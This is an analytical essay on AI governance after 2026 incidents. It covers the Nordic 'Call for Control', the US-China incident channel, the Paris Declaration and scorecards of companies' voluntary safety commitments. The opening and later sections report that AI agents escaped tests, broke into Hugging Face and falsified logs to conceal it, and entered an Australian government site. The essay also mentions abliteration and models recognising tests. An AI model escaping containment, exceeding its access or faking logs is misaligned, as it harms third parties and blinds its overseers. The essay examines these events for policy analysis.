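Heads of government, unlike the evaluators who meet through NAAIMES, can decide when a model goes on sale, and in the autumn of 2026 a number of them tried to reach an agreement. They were alarmed that, over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. In one case, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide it. An OpenAI model also entered closed parts of an Australian government site for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

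The year 2026 resembles a natural experiment, in which an event that no researcher arranged changes the conditions people face. If alarm makes governments converge, they should have agreed on more after the summer than before it.

The earlier agreements had many signatories but few specific commitments. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, accepted that frontier models could do catastrophic harm, but they named no test or limit. In Seoul six months later, companies including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu promised to set their own risk thresholds and not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The agreements of 2026 count as progress only if they brought in more of the key governments or committed some party to something more specific.

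### Norway and Finland ask for an institution

The first declaration began with an exchange of messages, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre wrote to Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes that Canada would join. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly.

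The call asks companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify them, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

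*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland accounted for two of them, its president and its prime minister. The version the Dutch government published the next day listed 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* gives 22 states, apparently because it counts each signature as a separate state. The call stayed open to other leaders, so the total may have risen since.

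The call's first request is oddly worded because it asks companies for mandatory testing, which only a government can require of every company. The signatories may have meant that they would legislate, but they did not promise to. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds that would bring states together. Those thresholds would be the hardest part to negotiate.

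The United States, China, Britain and France were all absent from the launch. Five of NAAIMES's ten members did sign: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Reporter.gr notes that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly use frontier AI rather than host the companies that build it. In threshold-model terms, they could join early because they gave up little by joining, as few of them have a developer whose releases a common rule would delay.

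The United States responded within two days. Trump told the General Assembly that the country would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, added that the speed of progress was no reason to restrict it with new structures of global governance. Stubb and Støre wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but DCNews reports that Stubb, expecting objections, was willing to put it elsewhere so that nobody would reject it merely for being a UN body. Støre hoped that the G7, or the G20 under Britain's presidency in 2027, would take up the subject. Kratsios objected to the proposed work, however, and moving it outside the UN would not change that work, just as NAAIMES's new name did not change what it did.

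### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington the same week. Late on Friday 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to notify each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what a notification would contain.

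China confirmed the dialogue and the channel the next day, as part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs. The two governments used different terms, however. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and in its statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* it respects the American wording without adopting it. If the two governments can't agree on what to call the technology, they will probably find it hard to write a definition that an official could apply in an emergency.

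The two governments also described different agendas. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel, expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. EconoTimes found neither subject in China's public summary. Pre-release checks are the closest either government has come to putting a release standard on the agenda, and so far only the United States has done so publicly.

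The two sides planned to hold the next round in November. VOA's experts expected it around the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, a list of staff for the channel, or a trigger for using it. It is unclear whether the round then took place, so it can't yet be used as evidence for or against the dialogue's value.

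### Six governments or nine

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. They produced a text that France calls the Paris Call and the Netherlands calls the Paris Declaration.

Official lists of the Paris Declaration's signatories conflict. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. A statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, reproduced in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds a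 tenth company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

The Dutch list may only record who attended. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the French presidency's account of the meeting, which has leaders present from exactly those nine countries, counting France as host. But Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan among the endorsers. Six governments are on every full list, and the other three are doubtful. Whether Britain and Japan signed matters for testing, because both have institutes that could carry out what the declaration describes. Their signatures would raise the number of signatories among NAAIMES's ten members from two (Canada and France) to four.

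On either count, far fewer governments back the declaration than backed the September call. Australia, Germany and Singapore signed in September but not in November. Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, BetaKit reports, and no Chinese developer is on either list. The European Commission backed the September call but did not sign the declaration. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

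The French presidency presented the text as the first to join companies' commitments in a coordinated international response. This is true only in the narrow sense that companies and governments signed the same text in Paris, whereas companies had signed their own in Seoul. About twice as many companies signed the Seoul commitments, including several that did not sign in Paris. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration even though the US government did not, which gives it some reach in the United States, the country that matters most.

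### What the Paris text asks of anyone

The verbs in the declaration show how firm each part is. Signatories "commit" or "agree" to some things but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others.

| Subject | What signatories promise | What each state or company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | To establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Which tests to run, what result is unacceptable, and by when |
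| Publication | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to create a public shared repository | What counts as sensitive |
| Safety standards | To ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities establish or recognise | The standards |
| Outside testing | Developers will support qualified independent evaluators where this is "appropriate and proportionate" | When it is appropriate, and whether it comes before release |
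| Shutdown | Developers will be able to stop models within their control, including during training and internal use | When to stop one |
| Incidents | To share information and build early warning systems | How to classify an incident, and how fast to report it |
| Whistleblowers | Policy makers will offer confidential channels | What legal protection comes with them |

The publication promise is the most useful for evaluation standards. The institutes' joint exercises had shown the importance of detailed records, and a standard format would make those records easier to compare. The repository could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results for small institutes to reuse.

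Signatories also recognise that NAAIMES can help make results comparable. This gives the United States a way to influence a framework it didn't endorse. If the Paris signatories turn to NAAIMES for their common format, that format may well be based partly on an American draft, as the network's first guidance was.

The promise about safety standards depends entirely on national law, although it sounds the strictest. A developer in the EU already has to comply with the AI Act. In a country with no frontier standards, the promise requires nothing until the government adopts some. The phrase "established or recognized" does let countries converge easily, since Bahrain, for example, could recognise European or British standards without writing its own.

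On release, the Paris declaration is weaker than the September call. Under the call, models would be tested before deployment, but the declaration doesn't mention testing before release. Its sentence on outside evaluation is qualified by "where appropriate", "as appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that now gives outsiders little access could read it as permission to continue. The declaration is also weaker than what companies promised in Seoul, because it has no equivalent of their pledge to hold back a model that crosses a threshold. It mentions the Seoul commitments as groundwork, so that pledge still stands, but it hasn't been extended to governments.

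The companies' presence probably explains some of this. Companies will sign only a declaration they can accept, whereas leaders writing one alone can ask companies for anything. The final text may therefore be milder and more likely to affect what companies do. Only the early drafts could confirm this.

The shutdown promise fits the summer's incidents better than a release condition would. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered the Australian site were taking part in tests or training, so a rule about what developers must do before release would have applied too late. A working shutdown system during internal use might have limited the damage. But the promise covers only models the developer controls. Several signatories publish their models' weights, and they can't switch off the copies that other people run. The declaration acknowledges one danger of this, "abliteration", in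 which somebody alters a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but it doesn't commit anyone to preventing it.

The larger omission is containment. In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents. They wanted developers to begin by keeping frontier models off outside networks altogether, which would have directly addressed the summer's failures. The Paris signatories agreed to share information about incidents and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but did not commit to creating one.

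Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observes that the French presidency's announcement gives neither a timetable nor penalties, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) adds that there are no shared risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the statement contained what was needed but would not work without regulators to follow it up. This seems too harsh for a standard reporting format, since institutes gain from using one even if nobody checks. The criticism applies fully to outside testing and shutdown, because these cost the developer money.

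At the meeting, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and wanted to put AI near the top of the G20's agenda in 2027. Sanae Takaichi of Japan supported more technical exchange but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. A common reporting format would satisfy both leaders, but Takaichi might not accept a common rule on when to withhold a model.

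### Similar fears, little trust

Washington and Beijing have identified similar AI risks. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent wanted to discuss autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. China's technical guidance for advanced systems also covers weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Xi told Trump that AI should always remain under human control, and the September call uses almost the same words. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had already affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

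Despite their shared fears, neither government has accepted limits. A few weeks before the summit, Trump urged American companies not to slow down. In a later post, also before the summit and quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he said that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and claimed that China wanted the same. If Trump was right about China, the two governments are in the worse equilibrium of the assurance game, and neither has offered to move first.

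Beijing has long suspected that limits proposed by Washington are meant to keep China behind. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side objected strongly to American restrictions on its AI industry. Two months later China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The suspicion has some basis, because the level of a capability ceiling determines which country it holds back. A ceiling just above today's best American model would block the next American advance, while one between the two countries' best models would stop China and leave the Americans where they are. Each side can therefore support limits in principle but object to almost any specific level.

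The United States and China also disagree about who should make the rules. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, an idea Trump rejected at the UN itself. The dispute is about influence as well as principle, because China would have more support in a body of nearly 200 members than in one designed by the United States and its allies.

### An alert that means something

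The missing trigger matters. If Chinese officials discovered an American AI agent inside a hospital's network, they would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. What they concluded from an American alert, or from silence, would depend on what American officials usually report.

Suppose that out of 100 such intrusions, 80 are accidents and 20 are deliberate attacks. If the United States reports nine in ten accidents and no attacks, 28 intrusions go unreported, and 20 of them are attacks. An unreported intrusion then has a 71% chance of being an attack. If it reports only one accident in ten, 92 intrusions go unreported and the chance is 22%, barely above the original 20%. A reliable channel therefore makes silence stronger evidence of an attack. This is useful, but if a genuine alert arrives a day late, an accident may be mistaken for an attack in the meantime.

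An attacker could also use the channel to report its own attacks as accidents. If the United States reported nine accidents in ten but also sent an alert for all 20 attacks, 22% of its alerts would be for attacks, and the alerts would do little to reassure anyone. China would want evidence, such as logs showing how the agent got out, but logs may also reveal how an American company builds and tests its models. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

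Triolo's first point is that each government has to hear about an incident before it can warn the other, so both need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for such a warning is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The United States is poorly prepared for this, because California's law wouldn't normally cover such a break-in and reports under it go to a state office.

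Other experts would set a higher threshold for alerts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the Hugging Face intrusion might not have led to an alert even if the victim had been Chinese, whereas under Triolo's it probably would have. A low threshold gives officials more practice because they send more alerts. A high one spares companies some embarrassment, but officials end up using the channel for the first time in a real emergency.

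### Can a hotline lead to common tests?

Optimists think agreement on extreme risks is enough to build on. The Strategic Foresight Group's proposal for an international compute band is based on this view. Stubb argued that guardrails would be in the interest of both the United States and China. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could support later cooperation.

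Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on the US National Security Council, is more doubtful and thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to agree to anything that might decide the race. McGuire still sees talks as a useful way for each government to understand the risks and build some confidence.

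Cold War history supports both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Less than two months later, they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. So rivals can move quickly from a hotline to a treaty. But diplomats had already been negotiating about nuclear tests for years, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from far away. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, and a dangerous AI training run is much closer to an underground test in that respect.

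A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to its defence minister. Calls about AI incidents could likewise go unanswered during a dispute over Taiwan, when an unexplained intrusion would be most dangerous.

McGuire seems right about release conditions. Any shared rule that delayed a launch would affect who leads, and neither government could be sure the other was applying it to models it used in secret. The record so far supports this view. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has offered to hold back a model.

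The optimists have a better case on measurement, although agreeing on a list of dangers achieves little by itself. Two governments can both fear AI-designed pathogens and still refuse to share the questions they use to test whether a model can design them, because those questions could help an attacker. Tests of hacking skill are just as hard to share, since each country might be testing a tool it hopes to use.

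Agreeing on which events trigger the incident channel could be an easier first step, because it requires a shared rule for classifying events but no comparison of models or disclosure of how capable they are. If both governments told companies to report every case in which an agent entered a foreign system without permission, they would have the same reporting rule in domestic law for a narrow class of events. The burden would be about the same for the leader and the follower. This fits Chan's suggestion that cooperation begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. The Paris signatories also want to align how they classify incidents, so the two efforts could arrive at one definition if someone publishes it.

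US-China rivalry also affects convergence among other countries. In September, the White House blocked testers from Britain, a US ally. It lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA. This was a real gain for joint testing, but it only restored Britain's earlier access. The Paris signatories can write a common format without asking Washington or Beijing, but they will still need developers, and sometimes the American government, to give them access to the newest models before they can report results on them.

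### Why the sequence doesn't prove cause

In the three months after the incidents, governments signed two declarations and set up a channel, and the people responsible often mentioned the incidents. The September call refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems. Its initiators cited Hugging Face in arguing that the matter was urgent. The incidents therefore very likely had some influence, but how much is unclear.

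A leader who signed in September could have been reacting to any of several other things happening at the same time, and may not know which one was decisive. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG the initiative responded to concerns voiced by representatives of AI companies. Some of those warnings were about the pace of development in general. Claude Mythos had also worried governments since April, and new models kept appearing, each more capable than the last.

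Some of the diplomacy was also already under way. ABC Color describes the Paris meeting as a continuation of contacts between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. The US-China channel built on an earlier plan for incident alerts, and the two countries had held official talks on AI in 2024. NAAIMES had published its guidance in July after months of work. Diplomats who already have a draft will naturally cite the latest scare to support it, so mentioning an incident doesn't show that they would have done nothing without it.

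The incidents don't make a good natural experiment because every government read about them, leaving no comparison group. Australia comes closest to a case of more direct exposure, since an agent entered one of its government's sites. Its prime minister signed the September call, but Australia is on neither list of Paris signatories, and its ministers announced a national law the day after the Paris meeting. This is only one case, but it may suggest that direct harm pushes a government to protect its own public first, as thalidomide did with drug regulators.

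Counting declarations also tends to overstate convergence, because governments that see no need for anything new don't sign a statement saying so. Virkkunen's view that existing European law was enough is on record only because a reporter asked. The count could instead understate convergence, since three or four months may be too short for it to show, and bank supervisors took years to get from a shared fear to an agreed capital ratio.

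Dated drafts would be better evidence of whether the incidents shaped the declarations. If French officials were already circulating a standard reporting format before the Évian summit, the summer's attacks can't be the reason it is in the Paris text, though they might be why companies accepted it. If "mandatory pre-deployment testing" appeared in Nordic drafts only after the Hugging Face attack, the case that the incidents had an effect would be much stronger. It would also help to know whether any government reversed a position it had taken in the spring. Trump's speech in September suggests that the United States, the most important of these governments, had not.

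## Studies of whether voluntary commitments are kept

Several of the companies that signed the Paris declaration had already made similar promises to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Several groups have since checked whether companies kept those earlier promises, but their scores measure different things.

### The White House promises of 2023

Sixteen companies made eight promises to the Biden White House, most of them in 2023. These included letting outsiders try to get harmful outputs from their models, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting their models' capabilities and limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept them. Two researchers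 scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, did worst with 13%. On protecting model weights the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports don't add up to that.)

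The main objection is that this method counts missing evidence as failure. A company scores zero if it guards its weights well but doesn't describe how, and security staff have good reasons not to describe it. The scores can also be too high. Eight of the 16 companies got full marks for watermarking although they make no images or audio.

The study also can't show that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the American institute.

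### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline and required a document. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out its risk thresholds, and the original 16 had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to do so. CSIS calls the Seoul text one of the two lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and thinks it was probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the Seoul summit.

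When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, graded the original 16. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and six got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Still, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the summit, so the deadline probably led some companies to write one.

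Publishing a framework is an easy requirement to meet, however. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the 12 frameworks and records which of nine elements each contains. All 12 describe safeguards for released models. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine specify when the company would halt a deployment, and eight specify when it would halt development. Only seven include a commitment to try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it.

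A count like this doesn't show how firm each promise is. For example, METR credits xAI with capability thresholds based on a sentence about thresholds that the company "may utilize".

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, tried to measure how firm the promises are. They scored the same 12 texts on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best passage on each criterion would have scored 54%.

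These scores are low partly because the companies are compared with nuclear operators, which have had decades to develop their rules. A more serious objection, which Stelling and colleagues accept, is that they scored documents rather than conduct, so a strong promise scores higher than a weak one even if the company breaks it. Companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, possibly because it is easy to promise restraint about models they aren't close to building. One of them, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, came third overall with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write, as the paper discloses.

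### How the grades compare

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the latest and broadest scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from safety benchmarks to protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts read evidence gathered up to 3 June and graded the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

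| | White House promises, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

A minister could fairly use this table to argue either that OpenAI keeps five promises out of six or that it barely passes, because the columns measure different things. The first shows whether there is any public sign that a company acted, the second how demanding its own rules are, and the third what experts think of its practice as a whole.

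The index is the hardest of the three to check. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential and sets no fixed weights, so outsiders can't reproduce a result. Two of the indicators also partly measure a company's relationship with the institute: whether it answered the institute's questionnaire, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. The index also isn't mainly a test of whether companies keep their promises, since a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still fail.

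### Promises that depended on rivals

The index's one finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

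Stelling and colleagues saw two companies loosen their frameworks during the study. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike the second, lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its text, dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and removed specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests.

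A rule that refers to competitors can loosen without anybody breaking it. Suppose two developers each allow their next model to be 10% riskier than the other's latest one. After ten releases, the risk could be about 2.6 times its starting level.

Anthropic made the most prominent change. In 2023 it introduced the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

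In its explanation, Anthropic (2026) wrote that parts of the original plan had worked. The policy had made the company build better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved too ambiguous for that. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. By the time a slower laboratory trial ends, more powerful models are available. Meanwhile, the federal government had done little, and some safeguards the policy might later require, such as keeping out the most capable state hackers, looked impossible for one company to put in place alone.

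Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

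In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy reverses the starting point of the earlier one. The earlier policy began with strict safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if a rival was lax, while the new one begins with lower safeguards and raises them if rivals do better. This matters in an assurance game because two companies with the earlier kind of policy would both start out strict and have no reason to change, while two with the new kind could each wait indefinitely for the other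 to improve. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is far ahead partly remedies this, but the promise lapses as soon as Anthropic thinks it has lost its lead.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, accept the company's point that the collective problem is real, but argue that Anthropic should then press harder for regulation. They think that a release with unacceptable risks is now more likely, and that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may use the change as an excuse. A real pause would, in their view, have been a convincing warning because it would have cost the company a lot. On balance they still came to prefer the new version. They had never thought a pause likely, and the earlier policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards.

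Two months later, Anthropic decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, which shows that a company can hold back without a pledge. But rivals can't plan around restraint they have no reason to expect, and a pledge helps coordination mostly by giving them that reason.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All of them want several companies, in China as well as the United States, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify, and none has offered to stop first.

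In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) suggests that companies and other institutions exchange their if-then plans in advance, including how they would get from a warning sign to a decision. The proposal is meant for emergencies, when prevention has already failed, but it might also help by giving Anthropic some of the evidence about competitors that its new policy requires.

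### Breach, drift and disagreement

A breach is a failure to do something that the promise clearly required. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, although it had committed to sharing them. Some breaches are trivial. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. A simple count of breaches would give this delay the same weight as Mistral's.

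Drift occurs when a company changes its promise to fit its conduct. After the late evaluations, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, the company narrowed that standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic published its reasons, but an auditor who checks conduct only against the current text will miss drift.

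Under the commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that the companies publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic's rewrite, which it argued for openly, meets that standard better than the smaller changes at Google DeepMind and xAI, for which Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification.

People can also disagree in good faith about what a company promised. The first version of Anthropic's pledge to pause had an exception for extreme emergencies, and from October 2024 a footnote contained a broader one for cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers nevertheless thought the pledge was unconditional. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and did not correct that impression. The Seoul text can also be read in two ways. A company could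 argue that its promise to hold back an intolerably risky model is one of the approaches that may evolve. Its critics could answer that only the methods may change, because otherwise the promise would have been worthless from the start.

The categories are sometimes hard to separate. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but conceded that this was getting hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with a higher one in version 3.0 of its policy. A critic could call this drift, while the company could say it had retired a measure that no longer worked. Such judgements are even harder to trust when models can recognise that they are being tested.

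### Little evidence of arbitrage

Strict governments would lose more if safety rules drove developers to laxer countries than if developers broke a few voluntary commitments. There is little evidence that this relocation happens in frontier AI, and no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or training runs to escape a safety rule.

A handful of AI products have reached Europe late or not at all. In 2024 Meta kept its Llama models that can interpret images out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and Apple held back AI features there because of a competition law. OpenAI left the EU and Britain out of that December's launch of its video generator, Sora, and added them about three months later. These cases all came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the reasons companies gave mostly concerned data protection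 or competition. Withholding a product from a stricter market is also different from moving work to a laxer one.

The lack of evidence isn't strong reassurance, because developers have had little reason to avoid the rules so far. Most frontier rules require documents that the big developers already produce, and the Commission has been able to fine them only since August. A fairer test would be to compare launch dates in Europe, Britain and the United States for models released before and after that month.

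### What a binding law adds

The EU has linked its voluntary Code of Practice to a binding law, the AI Act. The Act gives little detail on how developers should meet duties such as evaluating their models and keeping them secure, so the code supplies it. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must convince the Commission in some other way that it meets them. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for staying out of the code. A signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act.

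Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand a company's documents and examine its model. These powers would answer the main objection to the White House study, since academics have to guess what a company's silence means. The Act also does not excuse a company because a competitor is less careful. This weakens the argument about rivals pulling ahead, at least for companies that want to sell in Europe.

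The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a safeguard it had promised. California can fine the developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, which wouldn't deter it even if the state caught every case. The EU can fine a company with $50 billion in revenue up to $1.5 billion, so a company that size would lose money on average by skipping the safeguard if the chance of the full fine were above about 7%.

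Penalties work best against breaches, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of California's law, so honest disagreement would end up in court. A company can also put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy that the law doesn't cover. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and Stelling and colleagues assessed the company's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic could then rewrite the voluntary policy in February without necessarily changing what regulators can enforce.

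The first real test in Europe may come soon, as the European Commission could open its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's escapes as early as December, according to Bloomberg. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the escapes. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether that exclusion applies, because the agents reached the real world but nobody had meant to test them there.

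If the companies win that argument, only voluntary promises will cover the stage at which the summer's failures occurred. There has been no formal case or fine, so nobody can yet say whether companies keep their promises better when the Act backs those promises.
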